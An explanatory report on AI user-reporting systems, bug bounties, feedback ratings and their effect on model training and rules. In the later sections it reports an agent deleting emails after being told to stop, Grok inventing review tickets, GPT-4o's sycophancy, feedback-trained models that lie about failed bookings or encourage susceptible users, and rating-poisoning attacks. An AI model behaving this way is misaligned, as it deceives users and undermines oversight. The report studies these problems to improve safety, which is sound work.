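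Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving AI companies. Most of the incidents concerned the safety of what the AI produced, but the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. Bounties therefore give outsiders the least incentive to report the kinds of problems that most often become public.

### Why researchers take part

The rewards that attract researchers often don't cover their work. Suppose a researcher values her time at $50 an hour, and a 20-hour search has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that qualifies. Each search costs her $1,000 of her time, so each qualifying flaw costs her $10,000 on average. Even OpenAI's maximum reward of $7,500 would leave her with a loss, while Anthropic's $35,000 would pay well if she had the same chance of success.

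The sums are more attractive to someone who finds a flaw by accident. A user whose agent suddenly forwards his emails hasn't spent any time searching, and $250 may be enough to make him write a careful report. But he has to know the programme exists. The forum post suggests advertising it inside the chatbot, where ordinary users would see it.

Researchers also take part for credit. When OpenAI's first programme opened, more than 500 people signed up within days, and Fortune reported that many hoped to appear in its "hall of fame". A confirmed flaw can help a researcher get a job or publish a paper. This is one reason researchers want to disclose their findings, and why a confidentiality agreement makes a programme less attractive to them unless it pays more.

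A researcher can also prove her claim without asking reviewers to trust her, because they can try her steps for reproducing the flaw. This works as well for an unknown student as for a famous professor.

Finally, a good programme offers a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Among the policies Piao and colleagues examined, 67% of those that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest. The promise is especially valuable for AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic otherwise prohibit testing they haven't authorised.

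A safe harbour protects researchers roughly as NASA's receipt protects pilots, but it binds only the company that offers it. If a researcher tests whether an agent will misuse a shopping website, the website's owner could still object. OpenAI tells researchers who test its agents' connections to outside tools to comply with the tool providers' terms. The protection may also cover only work within the programme's scope, which leaves a researcher unsure whether she is protected if her test unexpectedly produces a jailbreak.

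Bounties can still frustrate bug hunters, who complain about slow replies, limited feedback and disputes over how serious a flaw is, according to earlier research that Piao and colleagues cite. Only 31% of the policies that didn't mention AI included any information about when the company would respond, compared with 65% of the policies that mentioned AI.

### Why a bounty wouldn't work for reports about people

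Bounties depend on reviewers being able to repeat what the researcher did. This is harder with AI models than with ordinary software, because the same input can produce different results. OpenAI therefore requires attacks that hijack an agent to work at least 50% of the time.

If a flaw appears in half of attempts, a reviewer can check it in minutes, because five attempts have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. If it appears in only 5% of attempts, five attempts have just a 23% chance of showing it, and the reviewer would need 68 attempts to reach 97%. Rare flaws can still do a lot of damage. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 100 people's agents, with a 5% chance of hijacking each, has an over 99% chance of hijacking at least one.

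The forum post argues that the 50% threshold is far too high for this reason. It also notes that the programme's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. A company could automate the 68 attempts, so the main obstacle to a lower threshold is probably the number of extra reports it would attract.

Reviewers can't verify a report of a person's misuse by reproducing it. If a man reports that his neighbour used ChatGPT to write threatening letters, a reviewer can test whether the model will write such a letter, but that doesn't show whether the neighbour asked for one. The provider may find the request in the neighbour's account if it can identify the account and has kept the chat, but otherwise it has only the man's word.

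Paying for reports of rule violations would make false ones profitable. Someone could publish a fraudulent chatbot from a second account, report it from the first and collect $250. Payment might also lead people to search a colleague's laptop for chats to sell. A false report of a flaw is less likely to earn money, because the reviewer will try to reproduce the flaw and fail.

Closing a fraudster's account stops one person, at least until he opens another, whereas repairing a flaw protects everyone who uses the product. Flaws in a model's behaviour may be only partly repairable. OpenAI has said that some of them "cannot be fixed directly", and Google says it may be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely. If retraining reduces the share of attempts that trigger a flaw from 50% to 5%, most users are safer, but a persistent attacker can still exploit it.

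OpenAI's programme rewards one kind of report that helps against misuse by people. Researchers can earn money for describing how banned users get back into ChatGPT. They don't have to accuse anyone, and reviewers can test the method on their own accounts. A provider could extend this to other weaknesses in its enforcement, for instance by paying for reports on how scammers' chatbots get past its checks on public GPTs.

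### One form for several companies

A flaw may affect models from several companies, and a researcher who wants to warn them all has to work out where to send each report and fill in a different form for each company. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI* (2026). Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others included US government bodies, independent databases and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities.

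The 12 reporting systems had little in common. OpenAI's security form had four required fields, while the one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had up to 20. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, and others only incidents that had already happened. Many of the researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

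Longer forms don't necessarily collect the right information. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the person reached it, since someone can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Reviewers also want to know whether a flaw is already public, because then they may have to act within hours, but only CERT and Google asked about this.

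Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The team's answer was a single form, FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
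2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and ends, because sending or even possessing such material as evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

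The form then suggests recipients based on the models affected. The reporter can send the same report, in a format the recipients' software can process, to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. She can also download the report and send it herself, without giving her name or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

Someone who wanted to report a flaw affecting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the three companies' vulnerability forms would have to complete at least 17 required fields, many of them for the same information. With FLARE-AI, she might have to complete only six. The difference would be larger if she also wanted to inform CERT, whose form has 13.

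When the paper appeared, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration. Several organisations had committed to receiving its reports, and security researchers had tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. Their comments led to improvements, such as an "unknown" option for answers. But Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or helps companies respond faster. A company that receives a FLARE-AI report may still need to ask for details that its own form would have collected.

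Letting people easily send a report to many organisations can also waste more reviewers' time. One mistaken report sent to 20 organisations could take up 20 reviewers, and many bounty programmes were already struggling with the reports they had.

### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

A bounty pays only for valid reports, but the company has to examine all of them. The cost of each valid report is therefore:

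*cost per valid report = reward + (cost of triage per report ÷ precision)*

Suppose an AI provider pays a $500 reward for each valid report and spends $100 of staff time reading every report it receives. If half of the reports are valid, each valid one costs the provider $700. If only 2% are valid, each costs $5,500, with most of that spent on reading the 49 invalid reports that arrive for every valid one.

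AI has made poor reports much quicker to write. A report with a 1% chance of earning a $500 reward is worth $5 on average. That is too little for a day's work, but it is good pay if an AI tool writes the report in a minute, and the same person can send a hundred.

Several programmes that reward people for finding flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, cut back in 2026. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left a bounty programme in January because they were receiving too many reports, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). By April, HackerOne had stopped accepting submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty.

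Google first tried to raise its standards for reports. In March it said it would stop accepting AI-generated reports to its open-source programme and ask for better proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Many of these reports described impossible ways to trigger a flaw, or real flaws that hardly mattered.

This didn't solve the problem. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google will still review reports it had already received and accept those about its software supply chain. It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Google's separate bounty for AI products remains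 open.

AI can find real flaws, so the trouble isn't simply a lack of ability. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that Google spent much of the year praising AI for finding flaws, and that the company's own agents have found vulnerabilities people had missed for years. Google can test what its agents find before anyone acts on it, whereas a stranger hoping for a reward may send the first thing the AI produces.

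Valid reports can also arrive faster than recipients can handle them. Privacy Guides attributes HackerOne's pause partly to AI speeding up reporting so much that recipients couldn't keep up with reading the reports and fixing the flaws. Better proof wouldn't help a volunteer who already has 40 genuine flaws to fix. Paying for fixes might, and Google has encouraged people to try its Patch Rewards Program instead.

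Some platforms now use AI to sort the reports. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) states that HackenProof, a bounty platform, triages 70% of submissions without a human and wants to reach 85% by the end of the year. This reduces the time staff spend on bad reports, but they may never see a good report that the software rejects unless they check a sample of the rejections.

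Other companies ask researchers to say whether they used AI. Piao and colleagues found two whose policies address this. The rule may help reviewers spot patterns, but people who send careless reports have little reason to answer honestly.

Bounty programmes could also charge a small deposit and return it if the report is valid or at least reasonable. With a $10 deposit, someone whose report has a 1% chance of earning $500 would lose about $5 on average, while someone whose report has a 50% chance would still gain $245 on average. The deposit would discourage some honest beginners, though, and charging one would be a bad idea when a teenager is reporting a dangerous answer. Providers need to keep their ordinary safety channels free, even if those also attract AI-written reports.

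### What users report on X without being paid

Many people who notice strange behaviour by an AI model post about it on social media, where they don't have to find the right form and others may respond within minutes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used such posts to look for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users didn't intend.

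The researchers searched X for posts between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

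| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the one that scored 8, a volunteer for a popular software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him.

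A chatbot can interfere with reporting by falsely telling users that their reports are under review. For months, Grok, the chatbot on X, told a user that human teams were reviewing his suggested corrections to Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. It invented ticket numbers and deadlines, although it had no access to any such review system. A user who tells a chatbot about a dangerous answer could be misled in the same way and never use the real reporting form.

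The researchers' count of 698 incidents includes unconfirmed cases of scheming and behaviour merely related to it, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. About three-quarters (516) received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. In an opinion column, Bordoloi argues that the report's language is more alarming than its data justify.

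Some of the incidents may have been mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but acknowledge that errors are hard to tell apart from deliberate misbehaviour. Screenshots can also be fake, or leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for the strange behaviour.

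The scoring could add errors. The researchers tested it on 52 posts, where Claude agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal rare mistakes, which matter when almost all posts are irrelevant. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 to one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about 459 of the 895 would be false alarms.

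The study must also have missed many incidents. It covered only X, where software developers and AI enthusiasts are more likely to post than, say, nurses or schoolchildren. Employees often can't share their chats, and users may not notice that an AI has deceived them. The true number could be much higher than 698, even if many of the 698 don't belong in the count.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. However, several new agents came out during those months. If people had given agents, say, 10 million tasks in the first month and 50 million in the last, the rate would have stayed at about six incidents per million tasks.

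The study can't provide a real rate because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents carried out. It is more useful for showing that something happens at all and finding cases worth investigating. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found.

Providers could follow up on such posts to measure more accurately how common a problem is. If several people complain on X that an agent deletes files after being told not to, the provider could count how often this happens in a random sample of its own records. The count would include users who never noticed the problem or never posted about it, but not customers whose chats the provider doesn't keep.

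## How reports change models and rules

A report can lead a provider to do more than warn or ban a user. The provider can turn a reported answer into a test for its next model, or use it to train a classifier or the model itself. The provider can also treat a group of reports as evidence that a rule needs changing. Providers disclose a little about how they use reports in testing and training, and almost nothing about how reports affect their rules.

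### Tests and classifiers

Adding a test requires fewer reports than other changes do, because one clear report is enough. Suppose a father reports that a chatbot told him to give his toddler an adult dose of a painkiller. Staff can remove the personal details, write down what a safe answer would contain, and put the question to every new model before release. OpenAI tells businesses that build on its models that feedback and other data they choose to share will help "measure model quality, and inform future evaluation and training".

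A reported case loses much of its value as a test if the provider also trains the model on it. The model may learn the right dose for the medicine in that case and still get the dose wrong for another medicine, so the provider has to keep some reported cases out of training.

A classifier needs many more examples, and the reviewers' decisions as well as the reports. In the hypothetical chat service described earlier, 80 of 200 reports were useful. The provider could train a classifier on those 80 as violations and on the other 120 as harmless chats that people mistake for violations. Such near misses are probably more useful for training than chats about recipes and homework. But if the provider skipped the review and treated all 200 as violations, it would train the classifier to flag harmless chats.

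Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as one use of people's chats and feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that help it enforce its usage policy. Mistral AI says it may use reported content to help "make sure that the services do not generate such illegal content again". None of the three companies says how many reports it has used in these ways.

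### How ratings train a model

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect the model more directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a model that has learned from a large amount of text into one that can hold a conversation:

1. It trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models.
2. It gives the model a prompt and has it write answers.
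3. It scores the answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.
4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

People can't score every answer by hand. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution, which is to train a second model, called a preference model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Other methods train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Either way, one user's rating can influence the answers other people get.

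Much depends on how heavily the company weights each signal. Suppose a user asks whether his business plan is good, and it isn't. The company combines two scores, with a weight of *w* on users' ratings:

*reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user score*

The table uses invented scores.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| User score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reward if w is 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
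| Reward if w is 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Training favours the honest answer until the weight on users' ratings passes one third, and then it favours flattery. This happens even though users' opinions haven't changed and the honest answer still gets the higher main score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened with the update described earlier that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

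The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

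Before OpenAI released the update, a few of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

That trial was a weak check on the training because one of its measures was how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model trained to please people who rate answers is likely to do well when the same kind of people rate it again.

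The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback therefore both contributed to the problem and helped reveal it. One explanation is that users rate one answer at a time but can complain about a pattern across many. A user may enjoy being told that his idea is brilliant and become suspicious only when the chatbot says the same about many of his other ideas.

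OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before release. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users in trials liked the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that people come to regret. But if OpenAI measured satisfaction by how often people came back, a flattering chatbot might still score well.

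### Harms that few people report

Reports can also mislead a provider about which problems are most common. Suppose a chatbot insults 100,000 users in a year and encourages another 100,000 in the false belief that their colleagues are spying on them. The provider might receive 10,000 reports about the insults but only 100 about the delusions, because most of the deluded users think the chatbot is right.

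| | Insults | Encouraged delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reports | 10,000 | 100 |
| Weight per report | 10 | 1,000 |
| Estimated cases | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Insults make up 99% of the reports, so a provider that trained its model on the raw reports would mostly train it to be polite. The provider can correct the totals by dividing the number of reports of each problem by the fraction of cases that users report. Each report of an insult then counts as 10 cases, and each report of a delusion as 1,000.

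The correction also magnifies errors. Even if the reporting rate is exactly right, chance could easily produce 80 or 120 reports of delusions instead of 100, changing the estimate to 80,000 or 120,000. If another 50 people mistakenly reported harmless chats as delusions, the provider would count 50,000 cases that never happened.

Weighting reports also can't reveal cases unlike the ones people report. If all 100 reports came from relatives who had seen the chats, the provider would learn a lot about users who live with their families but nothing about those who live alone. Giving the relatives' reports a weight of 1,000 wouldn't fill that gap and would make it harder to notice.

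The provider also has to get the reporting rates from a source other than the reports, for example by having reviewers read a random sample of chats. But a good sample already shows roughly how common each harm is, so the reports are then more useful as detailed examples than for counting.

A change in who gives feedback can look like a change in the model. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for Claude.ai chats that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Among chats that users had given feedback on, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers could not tell whether the increase came from the models, the mix of people giving feedback or something else.

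In their separate sample of 1.5 million chats from December 2025, about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle carried such a risk, compared with less than 1% of chats about software. If the figure for software were 1% and all rated chats concerned one of these two subjects, an increase in relationship chats from 10% to 30% of the total would raise the overall share at risk from 1.7% to 3.1%, even if the model behaved as before.

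### When users like a harmful answer

Some ratings would train a model to break the provider's rules. A fraudster may press thumbs-up for a convincing phishing email and thumbs-down for a refusal. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters ask for such an email, the model refuses 900 of them, and 5% of each group rate the answer. The provider receives 45 thumbs-down for refusing and five thumbs-up for helping. If it used these ratings in training without checking them, all 50 would push the model towards writing phishing emails.

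The provider can prevent some of this by checking whether an answer breaks its rules before using the rating. The check will miss a polite letter about an invoice that doesn't exist, but rewarding that letter does little damage, because an honest business would have wanted the same letter and only the user's intended use was fraudulent. Ratings matter most when the model should have refused to give the answer to anyone.

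Honest users can also approve of answers that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues found that chats that posed a moderate or severe risk of the kinds they studied got a thumbs-up more often than average. They had excluded users with malicious intentions, so fraud can't explain this result. Some people in the wider sample had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A user who rates the draft before sending it doesn't yet know whether they will regret it.

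A preference model may not solve the problem. In tests on artificial prompts, one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes preferred the riskier answer. A provider could ask a small sample of users about the same answer a week later, when they know how the advice turned out, but the people harmed most might be the least likely to reply.

### Models that exploit the people who rate them

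A model trained on ratings may learn to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small open-weight model from Meta. Other AI models played the users and rated the model's answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

In one setting, the model tried to book a flight for a user but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some simulated users gave it good ratings when it encouraged them, and within a few rounds it learned to do this.

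The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while continuing to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still do this when the background information did not describe these users as gullible.

This behaviour is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of users susceptible. Reading chats at random might not help much either. A reviewer who read 100 chats would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user, and might dismiss one or two bad answers as isolated mistakes.

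Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful chats from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant then began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

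Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, not real people. They got similar results with larger models from Google, but all the models were small by today's standards. Sharma and colleagues later found that some real users do give good ratings to answers that may harm them, which makes one of the experiment's assumptions more plausible. Their data don't show that Claude has learned to seek those users out.

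### Users who distort a model on purpose

Users can also manipulate a model through their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one person with an ordinary account could plant false information in a later version of a model using only prompts and ratings. The experiments used small open-weight models and mixed malicious ratings with ordinary ones.

When 10% of 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. A similar attack on coding advice led it to write code with a known security weakness in 60% of open-ended tasks. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary test of its knowledge would not have revealed the attack.

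The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share of the total, so millions of honest users would not necessarily drown out one attacker. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without any malicious ratings. With them, the rate rose to 73%, even when ordinary ratings outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happened because the malicious ratings all pushed in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concerned other subjects and did not cancel them out.

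False facts were much harder to plant when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, false information appeared in only 16% of its answers. The attack was also weaker with a second training method. The researchers told major providers about the attack, but could not test the safeguards that commercial providers use.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for unusual patterns in ratings as a defence, such as a sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. However, honest users also react suddenly when something goes wrong. A wave of complaints about an update that made a model flatter users could look like an attack, and a provider that automatically discarded those complaints would lose its best warning. Someone needs to read a sample of the chats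 before the provider discards any reports.

A provider could also limit how many ratings from each account it uses in training. With a limit of five, an attacker who needed 200 malicious ratings would have to open 40 accounts. This works only if the provider can tell which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic removes the user ID before using feedback, so it would have to apply the limit before removing the ID or replace the ID with a random code for each account.

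Written reports are less vulnerable to this kind of attack when a reviewer checks each one. There are too many ratings for anyone to read them all.

### Whether reports change the rules

Rules that changed because of user reports are much harder to find. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI calls learning from real-world use "a critical component of creating and releasing increasingly safe AI systems", but the actions it lists for responding to violations affect only particular accounts and pieces of content. Anthropic says in its DSA report that it monitors how Claude behaves after release and uses that feedback to improve safety, but gives no example. Neither document mentions a ban, product restriction or other rule that the company changed in response to user reports.

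The GPT-4o case comes closest. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update came out, so users had revealed a breach of an existing rule, not a gap in the rules. OpenAI instead changed how it tests and approves its models, and in its own account it gives different reasons for different changes.

| Change | Reason in OpenAI's account |
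|---|---|
| Withdrawing the update | Early use and internal signals, including user feedback |
| Testing for sycophancy before release | No release test had measured it |
| Blocking launches over behaviour problems | The company had given too little weight to its testers' doubts |

Only the withdrawal followed directly from what users said or did. Even there, OpenAI doesn't separate ratings and reports from its staff's own observations, and people were also complaining on social media. It is therefore unclear whether the buttons in ChatGPT provided the decisive evidence or whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly if nobody had used them.

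The same uncertainty would arise with most changes to a usage policy. Suppose that in January users begin reporting chatbots that imitate dead relatives, in March a newspaper covers the subject, in April a regulator asks questions, and in May the provider bans such chatbots. An outsider who sees only the new rule can't tell which of these events led to it. With each change, the provider could publish a sentence saying what prompted the change and roughly how many reports the provider had received. Providers might exaggerate how closely they listen to users, but an auditor could check the sentence against their records.

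Some of the best evidence for changing a rule may be in the reports that reviewers reject. If a policy prohibits imitating people without consent only when they are alive, reviewers will close every complaint about a dead relative as "no violation". Those reports lower the measured precision, but 300 of them would show that many people object to something the policy allows. More than 90% of the issues reported at Facebook broke no rule, so rejected reports would have been the larger source of information there. A provider can use rejected reports this way only if its reviewers record what each complaint was about.

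However, reports can't settle what the new rule should be. People complain about what has hurt them, while those who would suffer from a stricter rule have nothing to report until it exists. For example, a widow who finds comfort in a chatbot that imitates her husband won't send a report saying so. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. Asking a broad group would give the widow a say if it included people like her.

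### What a report exposes

A provider usually needs the surrounding conversation to judge an answer, so a report can expose far more than the user meant to report. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

A report on Gemini, Google's chatbot, can also share the user's other conversations with Google. Google (2026) says that when users turn off the Keep Activity setting, the company normally stores their new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its AI models on them. But if they send feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. A woman who reports a bad translation in the afternoon could therefore also share questions she asked about a miscarriage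 that morning.

| | Claude | Gemini with Keep Activity off |
|---|---|---|
| What feedback shares | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats |
| How long the company keeps it | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Link to the account | Removed before use | Removed from reviewed data |
| May help to train AI models | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic may keep a rated chat longer than one that breaks its rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps feedback for five years and chats that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years, although it keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven. An older help page, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*, gave a period of 10 years for feedback.

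A chat can still identify a user after the link to her account is removed, because she may have typed her name, her employer and the name of her child's school. Anthropic says in *Updates to our consumer terms* that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. Such tools can find a phone number more easily than they can recognise a combination of details that identifies someone, such as being a recently divorced dentist in a small town.

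Once a chat is unlinked from the user's account, the user may also be unable to delete it. Google says it keeps chats its reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer connected to the account. A provider could give each reporter a random code, store it with the chat, and delete the chat if the reporter later sent in the code. This would let people change their minds without telling reviewers who they were.

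The chat may also contain other people's secrets. Someone who reports bad advice about a friend's depression is sharing the friend's medical history, and the friend has no say in it. Reporting may also expose the user's own violations. Google says that human review helps it identify, address and report problems raised in feedback, and that the law sometimes requires this. A user who asked for a forged reference earlier in the conversation has a good reason not to report a dangerous answer.

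Businesses have similar worries about their documents. In its commercial products too, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user submits a rating, according to its *Is my data used for training?*. This may be one reason an employer would switch off the feedback buttons. Google offers more protection in Gemini Notebook, its tool for working with a user's own documents. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, human reviewers don't see the uploads, questions or answers of people with work or school accounts, even if they rate an answer. This keeps their documents more private, but it also means a reviewer can't check what went wrong.

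Providers could reduce the risk for everyone by showing users what a report will contain before they send it. A user reporting a faulty translation could then remove the other questions they had asked that morning. Some users would cut too much, and a few would edit the chat to mislead the reviewer, so the provider would need to mark where text was missing. It could then ask for more only when the remaining text wasn't enough to judge the answer.
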